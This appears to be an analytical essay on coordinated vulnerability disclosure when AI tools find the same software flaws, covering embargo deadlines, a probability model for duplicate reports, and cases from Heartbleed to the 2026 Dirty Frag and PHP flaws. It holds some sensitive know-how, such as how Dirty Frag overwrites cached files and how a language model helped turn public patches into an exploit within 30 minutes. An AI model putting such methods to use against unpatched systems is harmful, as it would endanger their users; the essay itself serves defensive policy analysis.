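| FIRST | No set length | None among the principles CERT/CC summarises |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | None |
| Anthropic | 30 or 45 days for reports from 2027, 90 days for earlier ones | None for a private report; it may publish technical details sooner after a patch if they are already public |

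CERT/CC, Project Zero, OpenAI and Anthropic all allow earlier publication when attackers are using a flaw. Project Zero and Anthropic aim for seven days in that situation. None of the four has a rule that changes the publication date if a second finder reports the flaw privately. The Linux kernel project has a separate rule for bugs found with AI tools, but it doesn't depend on how many people found the bug.

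### Shorter deadlines for every flaw

Project Zero and Anthropic have instead responded to collisions by shortening the deadline for every flaw. Silvanovich argues that language models have made several parties, including malicious ones, more likely to discover the same bug. Anthropic now expects that if one model can find a flaw, another can too, and ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes it as "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery". Outsiders cannot check that rate from the headline figures on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, because the confirmed findings include real flaws that turn out to have been reported already.

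With a general deadline, nobody has to prove that two reports are independent, and nobody can end an embargo early by sending the same report twice. The deadline also works when the finder doesn't know that a second report exists, as is usually the case for Project Zero.

However, a general deadline gives a flaw with ten finders the same date as a flaw with one. Help Net Security reports that Project Zero does not set dates by severity, because severity affects how much a flaw harms users but not how likely attackers are to find it. The Chromium data cast some doubt on this, since critical flaws had the highest rediscovery rate there. But if the chance of discovery should set the date, a duplicate report is among the best evidence of that chance, and Project Zero's policy does not use it.

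It is also doubtful that vendors can work this fast. By November 3, vendors had closed 57 of the 2026 reports on Project Zero's public list. They closed 19 of these within 30 days and 36 within 60, so two thirds of the fixes would have missed a 30-day deadline. Six more reports had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, five of them about Android or Google's Pixel phones. A 30-day deadline would probably be missed less often than this in practice, because vendors may work faster when the deadline is shorter, as they did when Project Zero introduced its first deadline.

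Small open-source projects may have even more difficulty. By November 2, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so that share may rise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic was giving maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted by ITPro, expects maintainers under this pressure to burn out and give up. The vendors Project Zero consulted said a harsh deadline could push them to fix the bugs it reported before more severe ones from other finders.

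Missing a deadline may also have become more dangerous. In its earlier explanation of the 90-day rule, Project Zero argued that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws does little to help attackers, because turning one of its reports into a practical attack takes substantial extra work. Silvanovich now assumes that attackers need almost no time to turn a patch into an exploit. If so, they can presumably also work quickly from a detailed report. The faster attacks that justify a shorter deadline therefore also weaken Project Zero's earlier argument that a missed deadline does little harm.

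### How much a duplicate should change the estimate

A vendor that does want to use duplicate reports could weigh them as in this example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose the second report about the image library had arrived six weeks into the embargo instead of one week. The maintainers start with the earlier estimate that other finders appear at an average rate of 0.059 a year, which is close to the RAND figure. They do not know the true rate for this flaw, so they use a curve called a *gamma distribution* to describe how likely they think different rates are.

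Two numbers define this curve, a *shape* and a *rate*, and the average is the shape divided by the rate. Here the shape is 0.5 and the rate is 8.5 years, which gives the average of 0.059. The curve puts most of the weight on very low rates of discovery and a little on higher ones. It is also easy to update. If *k* duplicates arrive in *t* years, the maintainers add *k* to the shape and *t* to the rate. The new average is

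(0.5 + *k*) / (8.5 + *t*),

and the chance that at least one more finder appears in the next *T* years is

1 − [(8.5 + *t*) / (8.5 + *t* + *T*)]<sup>0.5 + *k*</sup>.

Six weeks is 0.115 of a year. After one duplicate, the average is 1.5 / 8.615, or about 0.17 finders a year. The last column of the table assumes that one in five further finders is hostile. Nobody has measured that share, and it probably varies widely between products.

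| Evidence | Average rate per year | Chance of a further finder in the next 90 days | Chance of a hostile one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.059 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| One duplicate in six weeks | 0.17 | 4% | 0.8% |
| Ten duplicates in six weeks | 1.2 | 26% | 5% |

One duplicate triples the risk, but it remains small. The risk becomes serious with ten duplicates, which Anand's shopping flaw had within six weeks.

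The result depends heavily on the starting curve. Ten reports in six weeks is a rate of 87 a year, yet the updated average is only 1.2 a year, because the maintainers began with the equivalent of eight and a half years of evidence that such flaws are hard to find. Ten duplicates in six weeks would be almost impossible under this curve, so maintainers who received that many should conclude that the curve was wrong and not rely on the 26%.

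The earlier mixture of 10 easy flaws, each with a 60% monthly chance of another finder, and 90 hard ones gives a very different answer. If one duplicate arrives in six weeks, the chance that the flaw is easy rises from 10% to about 97%, and the chance of a further finder in the next 90 days is about 91%. If none arrives, the chance that the flaw is easy falls to 3%. Six weeks without a duplicate is therefore good evidence that the embargo is fairly safe.

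So the same single duplicate implies a risk of 4% or 91%, depending on what the maintainers believed beforehand. In real records, 20% to 30% of the browser and Android flaws with one duplicate later received more. Patches cut short the time in which more duplicates could appear, so the risk for a flaw that stays unpatched is probably higher. For popular software, 20% to 30% is a better starting point than 4%.

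### Weighing a hostile finder against certain exposure

Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone else will find the flaw in the next 90 days. If one in five finders is hostile, the chance that an attacker will find it in that time is about 6%. An attacker could also have found it unnoticed in the six weeks that have already passed, which might raise the total risk to about 9%.

Publishing everything before a patch is ready is certain to give the flaw to every attacker, and it helps only the users who respond to the warning. If a secret attacker would do as much damage as a public release, immediate publication is better only if more than 91% of users switch off image previews, which few warnings achieve. A lone attacker will usually reach fewer people than a crowd, which raises the required share further. But a secret attacker can also pick the most valuable targets and is harder to detect,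 which lowers it.

Publishing only the mitigation is a closer call. Let *H* be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw anyway, *g* the added chance that the warning leads one to it, and *m* the share of users who follow the advice. Silence leaves an expected exposure of *H*. A warning leaves about (*H* + *g*)(1 − *m*). The warning is therefore better when

*g* < *H* × *m* / (1 − *m*).

With *H* at 9% and half of users following the advice, the warning must add less than 9 percentage points to the attackers' chances. If 80% follow it, the limit is 36 points. Advice to switch off image previews could easily exceed the 9-point limit, because it directs attackers to a small library, and the AISLE and Semgrep experiments suggest that most of the work in finding a flaw is locating the right part of the code. Advice to block all traffic from outside an office network would reveal much less.

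Once attackers are using the flaw, *H* is 100%, and a warning that half of users follow is worthwhile however much it reveals. This supports the seven-day deadlines for flaws under attack. A private duplicate is much weaker evidence, so it should not trigger the same response.

Shortening the embargo avoids most of these drawbacks as long as a patch is ready by the new date. But a rushed patch may reveal the flaw to attackers without fixing it. Under the gamma curve, publishing four weeks sooner lowers the chance of a hostile finder by about 0.3 percentage points after one duplicate and about 1.8 points after ten. If hurrying raises the chance of a faulty patch by more than it lowers the chance of a hostile finder, the maintainers should take the extra time. Under the easy-and-hard mixture, publishing four weeks sooner lowers the chance of a hostile finder by about 11 points after a single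 duplicate, so hurrying makes much more sense.

Based on these numbers, the image library's maintainers would do better to refuse the company's Friday date, tell both finders that someone else has found the same flaw, and replace the 90-day date with the earliest day a tested patch can be ready. If the company insists on Friday, the maintainers should ask it to publish only the mitigation.

### Heartbleed: two days early

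Heartbleed shows how much depends on when someone recognizes that separate reports describe the same flaw. It let anyone read up to 64 kilobytes of memory per request from a server running OpenSSL, and that memory could contain passwords or encryption keys.

Neel Mehta of Google found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL in March 2014, and Google's engineers had written a patch by March 21. Google told the OpenSSL team on April 1. Mark Cox of OpenSSL wrote shortly afterwards that the team first planned to release a fix that week, then moved the date to April 9 to prepare properly. Google had also told some infrastructure providers under embargo, and Cox wrote that OpenSSL did not know which ones.

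On April 2 or 3, engineers at Codenomicon in Finland found the same flaw. They reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre rather than directly to OpenSSL. On April 5, Codenomicon registered heartbleed.com. Two groups were now preparing to announce the same flaw without knowing about each other.

The Finnish centre contacted OpenSSL on April 7, and OpenSSL released the fix the same day. CERT/CC attributes the haste to a suspected leak. Cox instead said that two finds of the same flaw at the same time increased the risk of leaving it unpatched. Both reasons may have contributed.

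The second report brought the release forward by only two days. Even if Heartbleed was as easy to find as the easy flaws in the mixture, there was about a 6% chance that another finder would appear in those two days, and about a 1% chance that a hostile one would. Releasing early also meant that distributors and large websites had two fewer days to prepare for a flaw that attackers could use as soon as they read about it. On these numbers, the second find alone was a weak reason to hurry. A suspected leak was a stronger reason, because a leaked secret can spread within hours.

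The earlier delay did more harm. For about four days, OpenSSL had one report and the Finnish centre had the other. If the centre had contacted OpenSSL as soon as Codenomicon reported the flaw, everyone would have had most of a week to agree on April 9, or to bring the distributors in sooner.

### Meltdown and Spectre: several finders, one embargo

The vendors did put the finders of Meltdown and Spectre in touch with each other. Both flaws come from a shortcut in modern processors, which guess what a program will do next and start the work in advance. A processor throws away the result of a wrong guess, but the discarded work leaves traces in its fast memory that an attacker can measure. Meltdown uses those traces to read the operating system's protected memory. Spectre makes another program reveal its own data.

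Jann Horn of Project Zero reported Spectre to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017, and reported Meltdown within the next two months. A group that included the cryptographer Paul Kocher found Spectre independently. Teams at the German company Cyberus Technology and at Graz University of Technology in Austria also found Meltdown. The Graz team wrote to Intel in early December and learned that others had already found the flaw.

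The finders joined a single embargo due to end on January 9, 2018, and several of them later wrote joint papers. The Meltdown paper thanks Intel for giving a clear timeline and connecting the researchers involved.

The additional finders of Meltdown did not bring the publication date forward. Project Zero's usual 90 days had run out on August 30, 2017, and the team had granted more time. It lists the case as one of 10 extensions among 2,103 cases, with disclosure after 216 days. The decision fits the calculation above. Several teams had found Meltdown within about six months, so there was a real chance that a hostile group had it too. But ordinary users had no simple way to protect themselves, and publishing without patches would have exposed most of the world's computers.

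The embargo ended six days early because Linux developers were working on the repair in public. In late 2017, they were rushing through a large change that separated the operating system's memory from that of ordinary programs, with little explanation of the urgency. On December 26, an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the change, and his explanation suggested that the flaw involved the processor's guesses about which instructions to run next. The news site The Register reported on a serious flaw in Intel's chips on January 2. By January 3, outside researchers were showing that they could reproduce the attack. Google published its findings that day, explaining that the press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of exploitation.

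Connecting the finders had dealt with the danger that one of them would publish alone, but it did not hide the patches. Under Openwall's rules for linux-distros, a flaw generally counts as public once its fix is in a public repository, with occasional exceptions when the change does not look like a security fix. The Linux change had been disguised in this way, but the disguise failed once enough people asked why the developers were in such a hurry. The long embargo also left out some projects. OpenBSD's developers, for example, learned of the flaws when the public did and could only then start their repairs.

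## Should flaws found with AI tools be treated as already public?

In the spring of 2026, some maintainers of free software began treating flaws found with AI as public after the first report, without waiting for a second. They argued that if one person's AI model had found a flaw, somebody else's would soon find it too, so an embargo took effort and protected nobody.

Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, opened the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on April 28. His projects were getting a seemingly endless stream of reports from people who searched the code with language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find the same flaws, and to stop embargoing them. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, reasoning that a model will give a similar result to anyone who asks a similar question, so maintainers should consider the flaws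 it finds "already publicly known".

Two people who handle such reports supported him from experience, though neither gave a count of duplicate reports. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, had seen several independent groups report the same flaw during an embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), had seen it happen in the few days developers need to merge a fix.

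Secrecy also has drawbacks. In a second message, Stanley wrote that his projects, which already limit embargoes to 90 days, were handling so many private reports that they had begun to break embargoes by accident, before distributors had enough warning. A few overworked coordinators and maintainers were doing all the work, which the wider community could help with if reports were public. Bachmeyer added that working in secret can itself delay the patch.

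Stanley also worried that companies train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asks a chatbot to help write a patch might reveal the flaw to the chatbot's other users. Colleagues told him that some business contracts rule out such training, and that new data takes around six months to reach a public model, after a 90-day embargo has ended. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the developer Greg Dahlman made the same point about 14-day embargoes. The timing argument is sound as long as the lag stays that long, but it addresses only the worry about training. Two people who run the same model on the same code can find the same flaw even if the model was never trained on it.

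Some colleagues did address the possibility that someone else could find a flaw with the same model. They said public models are slow and expensive, so this is like saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. The duplicates that Lang and Kroah-Hartman describe suggest that finding a flaw often takes little time or money. Even so, Stanley kept embargoes for the time being. He kept reminding colleagues to use them only when necessary and to be careful with public models during an embargo.

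### What the Linux kernel changed in May 2026

Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* cites Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer, who said in March that the Linux kernel developers' private security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier.

On May 6, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, proposed a rule that any security bug found by AI be treated as public. He limited this to bugs found with "more or less standard AI tools", without special hardware or the resources of a state (quoted in Peisach, 2026, *Documentation*). Kroah-Hartman agreed, citing the number of duplicates.

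The developers adopted a rule that month in *Security bugs*, the Linux kernel's page on how to report vulnerabilities. Under the rule, anyone who used AI assistance to identify a bug "must treat it as public", because in the security team's experience several researchers find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The rule doesn't include Torvalds's limit to standard tools, so it covers a company with its own private search system as well as a hobbyist with a chatbot subscription.

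The finder should still keep the *reproducer*, the file or program that triggers the bug, private because turning it into an exploit can take little extra work. The finder should mention that one exists and send it only if a maintainer asks. Peter Zijlstra, another kernel developer, had suggested a looser rule that would let people publish a reproducer for a crash but not a full exploit. A message from Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, shows that Torvalds liked how clear this rule was. Under the adopted text, however, finders should keep every reproducer private.

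Bugs found without AI are mostly still reported the old way. The finder writes privately to the maintainers and usually copies the security team. Once a fix is ready, its release can wait up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that others can test it and prepare their updates. Fixes for public bugs go out immediately, so a bug found with AI, which is treated as public, gets no embargo. Someone who is unsure whether a bug is serious enough for the security list should report it privately.

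The finder has to test a reproducer but doesn't have to publish it, so Tom's Hardware simplified this when it wrote that reports must include a verified one. The kernel's own page is inconsistent about where the report should go. In the section Tarreau added in May, the report goes to a public list. Later instructions for AI assistants have them send only the patch to the list, and the report and reproducer to the maintainers alone. A finder who follows the later instructions publishes less, although the patch itself reveals a good deal.

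Torvalds explained the change on May 17, in a message that Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes. He wrote that the security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", and that keeping these reports private made the duplication worse because "the reporters can't even see each other's reports". Maintainers then have to answer every duplicate. On a public list, a finder can search for a bug before reporting it, and can add a patch or a test to someone else's report.

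That is a strong argument about workload but a weaker one about attackers. Torvalds complained that maintainers kept telling people that a bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier. Such reports come from people who searched an old version of the code, so they are not evidence that two people found an unpublished flaw at the same time. The security team published no count of duplicates, and it describes AI tools as efficient at finding bugs in rarely explored areas of the kernel, where a second finder is presumably less likely.

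Joshua Peisach objected to the proposal before the developers adopted it. He accepted that anyone could in theory find these bugs, but pointed out that the same is true of every bug in open-source code. Someone still has to look in the right place, and an announcement draws attention to a bug that few people knew about. He asked whether the rule, if the kernel had to have one, could at least be temporary, since a codebase contains a finite number of bugs.

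### BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS

DNS servers translate names such as example.org into numeric addresses. Developers of three of them, BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, gave a joint talk in May with a colleague from the Czech domain registry. Their slides, *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026), warn that once a language model has found a flaw, others may find it independently, and add "Embargos not upheld". Alan Coopersmith of Oracle cited the slides and the kernel's rule as signs that other maintainers agreed with Stanley.

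The words on the slide could be a policy or just a complaint that embargoes keep failing. BIND's written policy is clearer. ISC, which develops BIND, told users in *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026) that it still writes fixes in a private repository and publishes them only right before a release. It also still sends early notices about flaws that score 7 or higher on CVSS, a ten-point severity scale.

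ISC did change two other practices. It had informally limited itself to one security release per quarter, and now expects to include security fixes in every monthly release. It also publishes the tests that reproduce a flaw when it discloses the flaw, because language models can mostly discover them anyway. ISC has therefore accepted that Stanley's argument applies after a patch is released, but not before. It planned to reconsider at the end of the year.

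Besides duplicates, these projects received many invalid reports, which developers would still have to reject if embargoes ended. According to Špaček and colleagues, fewer than 10% of the reports about BIND and about 5% of those about PowerDNS described valid vulnerabilities. BIND's developers had triaged 130 outside reports and still had about 500 of their own findings to check.

### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

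While the kernel developers were debating the rule, two serious flaws in Linux became public within about a week. Both let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

The first, Copy Fail, had been in the Linux kernel for nine years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* names Taeyang Lee as the finder. The Record's *dirty frag linux kernel hit by second major bug* credits the security company Theori, which used its own AI tools. According to The Decoder, the AI scan took one hour, and the team published the flaw in late April with a 732-byte script that worked on nearly every version of Linux. Within days, Iranian attackers were using it to hijack servers. They could copy the published script, so the attacks do not show that anyone else knew of the flaw before publication.

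Dirty Frag is a pair of related flaws found by Hyunwoo Kim. To save time, Linux keeps recently read files in memory. A program can attach part of such a file to network data without copying it. The kernel's networking code then decrypts the data in place, which overwrites the copy of the file in memory, even if the user only had permission to read it. An attacker can use this to alter a program that runs with administrator rights, and then run it. One flaw is in ESP, part of the code for encrypted connections, and the other is in RxRPC, which supports a shared file system.

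The table follows Laovakul and Pawanawiwat's reconstruction in *Dirty Frag*. The embargo's end date comes from iTnews and the report of attacks from The Decoder.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 29 | Kim reports the RxRPC flaw privately to the kernel's security team and posts a patch on a public mailing list |
| April 30 | Kim does the same for the ESP flaw; nine hours later, Kuan-Ting Chen also reports it |
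| May 4 | Chen posts a different patch for the ESP flaw, using the approach that the developers later adopt |
| May 7 | The ESP patch enters the public networking code; Kim tells the Linux distributors, under an embargo until May 12; an outsider publishes an exploit for the ESP flaw; Kim publishes everything |
| May 8 | The ESP patch reaches the main kernel, while RxRPC still has none; Microsoft confirms attacks within about a day of publication |

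Kim had agreed with the maintainers in advance that he would publish everything if somebody else leaked the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), he also got the distributors' agreement before publishing. None of them had a patched kernel ready then, though one, AlmaLinux, released updates the same day.

### Did the outsider find the flaw independently?

The Decoder reports that third parties had independently discovered the same class of vulnerability. The Record quotes Kim as writing that an unrelated third party "independently published the exploit". This explains how the exploit became public, but not how its author learned of the flaw.

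A developer known as SiCk gave a different explanation on the day of publication. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) says that the ESP patch appeared in the public networking code, and that Brad Spengler, a security developer, publicly remarked that it looked like a fix for a flaw of the Copy Fail type. SiCk read the patch, worked out how to attack unpatched machines, and published an exploit that credited Kim and Chen with the discovery. By his account, he did not know about the embargo and had no access to Kim's exploit. He told iTnews that he used no AI to discover the flaw, and that he could not break an embargo he had never agreed to.

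James (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, accepted this account. He works on the Linux distribution Gentoo but was speaking only for himself, and he had seen people confuse the exploit with a leak. The account also fits the order of events, since the patch came before the exploit. Some doubt remains because Kim did not name the outsider, and SiCk claimed only that "at least one" of the exploits in circulation came from the public patch. But iTnews treats SiCk as the person who ended the embargo, and he most likely inferred the flaw from the patch.

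Dirty Frag is therefore poor evidence that AI models make secrecy pointless. Chen's report is the better example of simultaneous discovery. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat call it independent, but Kim's patch had been on a public list for nine hours by then, so the timing alone cannot rule out that Chen had seen it.

A more basic problem with the embargo was that kernel developers normally review patches in public, so descriptions of both flaws were available for a week before Kim told the distributors. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat conclude that the embargo was protecting Kim's exploit, not the secrecy of the flaws. That protection may still have been useful, because the confirmed attacks came after working exploits were public, although someone may have used the flaw unnoticed during the week before. The kernel's rule similarly makes the bug public but withholds the reproducer.

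The same uncertainty about independence soon arose again. A message on the oss-sec mailing list describes a later patch for four variants of Dirty Frag that were published between May 13 and 15. Sultan Alsawaf of CIQ found one of them and generated its exploit with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When another group published a further variant a day later, a colleague of Alsawaf suspected that the group had started from his public post.

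### When a patch is enough to write the exploit

SiCk needed skill to get from the patch to an exploit. Himanshu Anand, the Cloudflare analyst who was the eleventh person to report the shopping flaw, had help from a language model. According to The Decoder, he downloaded the changes from several security patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, and used the model to help write an exploit. It took 30 minutes, while experienced specialists used to need days. The model could use the patches to locate the flaw, which is usually the hard part.

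Douglas Bagnall of Samba drew the opposite conclusion to Bachmeyer. AI tools make a flaw harder to keep secret, but they also make it more valuable for every distributor to release the patch at the same time. If some distributors release a patch on Monday and others on Friday, anyone can use Monday's patch to attack the customers who are still waiting. Bagnall thought this mattered most for opportunistic attacks by people with little skill, who previously could not have written the exploit.

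He added that much depends on how people install the software. Some of his colleagues seem to spend all their time at work planning upgrades of OpenStack, which runs large cloud systems, while small programs on their own workstations update automatically. He doubted that all these projects should follow the same security process. Samba itself was carrying on much as before.

The kernel is a hard case on this view because its developers can often fix a bug in days, but most people get the kernel through a distributor. Under the new rule, distributors get no head start on attackers when a bug is found with AI.

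### Are duplicates rare, and do attackers use these flaws?

A participant writing as ROI AI, from a company's sales address, doubted that duplicates were common. The participant had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. The participant also argued that duplicates would be useful, because they show maintainers which flaws to fix first, but that publishing reports would put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers.

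Even a sample of 12 reports provides some evidence. Suppose a third of a project's valid flaws are each reported exactly twice and the rest once, in line with Bagnall's estimate for Samba. Then 100 flaws would produce about 133 valid reports, and about 33 of those, or a quarter, would be second reports. The chance that 12 reports include no second reports is 0.75<sup>12</sup>, or about 3%. So this project probably either received fewer duplicates than Samba or had maintainers who did not tell the reporter about them. Bachmeyer suspected the latter, since many maintainers have stopped answering reports that they believe came from an AI tool.

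He did partly accept the point about priorities, because a flaw with several finders is probably easy to find. Bachmeyer took this as a reason to drop the embargo and hurry. But a maintainer can move such a flaw to the front of the queue and still keep it private while repairing it.

The security company VulnCheck knew of attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI tools, or about 1.3%. One might expect a higher share if attackers were finding the same flaws with the same tools, but these figures may not settle how much danger there is.

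But the figure cannot show how many attackers know of a flaw before it is public. It counts only attacks that somebody noticed, and an attacker who has not yet used a flaw leaves nothing to notice. Suppose attackers had secretly known of 212 of the 1,061 flaws, a fifth of the total, and defenders had caught them using 14. VulnCheck's figure would be the same if attackers had known of none and learned of all 14 from public advisories, as they probably did with Copy Fail. The 1,061 also exclude any flaw that only attackers have found. The figure is more useful to an administrator deciding which patches are urgent, because it suggests that known attacks on AI-found flaws are uncommon.

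### Which flaws the claim fits

Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on how likely it is that an attacker already has the flaw, and on how long users would be exposed if the maintainers worked in public. Let *h* be the chance that an attacker has the flaw throughout an embargo of *E* days. If the maintainers work in public instead, every attacker can learn of it for the *P* days it takes to write a patch, and for *D* further days while distributors who had no warning prepare their updates. Working in public then causes less exposure when

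*h* > (*P* + *D*) / *E*.

The examples below use invented numbers. The last column is based on the earlier assumption that one in five finders is hostile, so the chance that *k* other finders include at least one attacker is 1 − 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Kind of flaw | *P* | *D* | *E* | *h* must exceed | Other finders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to fix, updates install themselves | 3 | 0 | 14 | 21% | 2 |
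| Quick to fix, updates come through distributors | 3 | 4 | 14 | 50% | 4 |
| Slow to fix, updates come through distributors | 60 | 4 | 90 | 71% | 6 |

The formula assigns the same harm to one hidden attacker as to a public report, so it usually favours working in public too much. But a public report without a reproducer helps attackers less than the formula implies.

Bachmeyer's claim fits a flaw that many people find with ordinary tools and that maintainers can repair in days, especially if the software updates itself. It would also fit the shopping flaw if most of its eleven reporters found it independently. It does not fit a flaw that takes months to repair, or one that a single team found with unusual tools or great effort. Echo's comparison suggested that other models may miss what one model finds.

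The kernel's rule uses AI assistance as a sign that a flaw is easy to find. This is simple to apply, but it depends on finders admitting how they worked, and it doesn't distinguish a flaw that every chatbot can find from one that took a specialised system weeks to find. Before deciding on an embargo, maintainers of open-source software could measure this more directly by running several widely available models on the affected part of the program, without any hint about the flaw, and counting how many find it. The test would reveal little because the code is already public. If most of the models find the flaw within an hour, an embargo of several weeks is unlikely to keep it secret.

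## What went wrong with the PHP flaws of October 2026?

In August 2026, at least two teams using AI tools found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The maintainers kept the flaws secret for ten weeks while they prepared a patch. The embargo broke in several places on its last day, and governments took websites offline before the patch was available.

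According to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), CVE-2026-109618 can make PHP treat half-built data as complete after it runs out of memory, and CVE-2026-109619 can let leftover data from one request affect the next. The pair, known as PHP2Shell, can let an attacker run code on a web server without a password, and each scores 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

PHP's developers had known about the first flaw for two years. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP's source code, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that a core developer noticed the memory flaw while fixing a problem from that audit. Somebody suggested how an attacker might use it, but nobody found a method that worked. The security team drafted several fixes. One would have broken existing programs, another would have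 given attackers a new way to crash servers, and a third would have required changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix, so the work stopped and restarted for months.

Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues at Quarkslab published the audit with two security issues blacked out while PHP's developers worked on them. The memory flaw was probably not one of these, since the developer found it while fixing something else.

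### The timeline

Calif, a Californian security firm, audited PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives people access to its models so they can look for flaws in open-source software. Wiz is a security company owned by Google. Chainguard, which supplies ready-to-run software packages called *images*, had received the patch in advance, as had the Linux distributors.

The August dates come from the finders' own timelines, reported in OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026), and from OpenAI's announcement, reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Most of the October times come from the PHP Foundation's October 21 statement, reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). The entries for Amazon and Cloudflare come from the companies themselves.

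| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first flaw, and the repair stalls |
| July 30, 2026 | Calif joins Patch the Planet and starts auditing PHP |
| August 1 | Ryan Austin of Calif finds several possible lines of attack |
| August 11 | Calif reports the first flaw to PHP; OpenAI's researchers identify it the same day |
| August 15 | PHP confirms that Calif's demonstration attack works |
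| August 19 | Wiz finds its first flaw |
| August 21 | Calif reports the second flaw |
| August 24 | Wiz reports to PHP |
| October 17 | Someone tries the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers spread on forums and social media |
| October 20, 19:30 | PHP announces the release and moves it from 14:00 on October 22 to 14:00 on October 21 |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
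| October 21, about 05:00 | Cloudflare's firewall rules against the attack go live |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes images that contain the fix |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

### Were the discoveries independent?

Reporters interpreted the Foundation's account differently. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, wrote that Calif discovered the flaws and that OpenAI, Wiz and another organisation later verified them. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, wrote that OpenAI, Wiz and the security company Trail of Bits found the same flaws while auditing PHP. The difference matters because checking a known flaw provides no evidence of how easy it is to find.

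Wiz very probably made its discovery independently. UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which relays a report in TIME, says that in early August, Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik asked an AI agent whether a known weakness in WordPress also worked against Drupal, another program for running websites. Eight hours later the agent reported that the weakness did not work against Drupal, but that it had noticed a problem in PHP itself. Tzadik first thought the model was mistaken. Wiz and Calif started working together only after both had reported to PHP. OpenAI also describes Wiz's find as independent, although OpenAI competes with Wiz's owner. Accounts differ on how much Wiz found. Tom's Hardware writes of one additional flaw, while DonanımHaber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekâsı, PHP'deki kritik açığın bulunmasına yardımcı oldu* says Wiz found and reported both.

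OpenAI's own find is harder to count separately. OpenAI funded Calif's audit and supplied the model, and its researchers identified the flaw on the same day Calif reported it. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, citing WIRED, calls OpenAI's find independent. The researchers may not have seen Calif's report, but they were working in the same programme on the same code, so an estimate of how easily unconnected groups find such flaws should treat Calif and OpenAI as one group. Greig gives no date for Trail of Bits' find, so it is unclear whether that one was independent.

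That leaves two groups whose first reports arrived 13 days apart. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though Wiz gave more of the credit to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used only generally available models and thought that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. If that history included the stalled repair, Calif had a hint about where to look. Wiz's agent was looking for something else, so its find is better evidence that other people could also have found the flaw by accident.

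### What each leak gave away

The first leak contained almost nothing technical. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* identifies one of the people who spread the CVE numbers as petecooper, a self-employed consultant who posts on the forum Hacker News. He wanted to warn people who follow PHP's four-weekly releases that this one was urgent. His contact had told him there was no embargo, and her own contact had told her the same.

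The numbers show only that two flaws exist. The posts also included a severity score of 10.0, which was wrong but still helped readers narrow down where the flaws were. A flaw scores that high only if a remote attacker can use it without logging in, so readers could rule out the parts of PHP that outside requests never reach. PHP published the correct score of 9.2 that evening, and it supports much the same inference.

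PHP withheld the list of affected versions. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) told administrators to assume that every installation was affected. A version list can strongly hint at where a flaw is, because the flaw probably entered the code between the last safe version and the first affected one, and anyone can compare the two. Wiz later traced the flaws to PHP 5.4, which is more than ten years old.

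Calif's video showed its attack working against several targets. A viewer could infer that a practical attack existed and that the fault was in PHP, not in one website's code. Calif deleted the video, but copies kept circulating, and the Foundation said the copies sped up other people's attempts to write an exploit. The Foundation examined several of these attempts that evening and found none that worked.

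Firewall rules can also reveal a flaw. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* criticises another provider for switching on protection across its network before the agreed date. Anyone can send test requests to such a network, see which ones it blocks and work out what the rule detects. The complaint seems to fit Cloudflare, whose rules went live for all customers, including free ones, about nine hours before the release.

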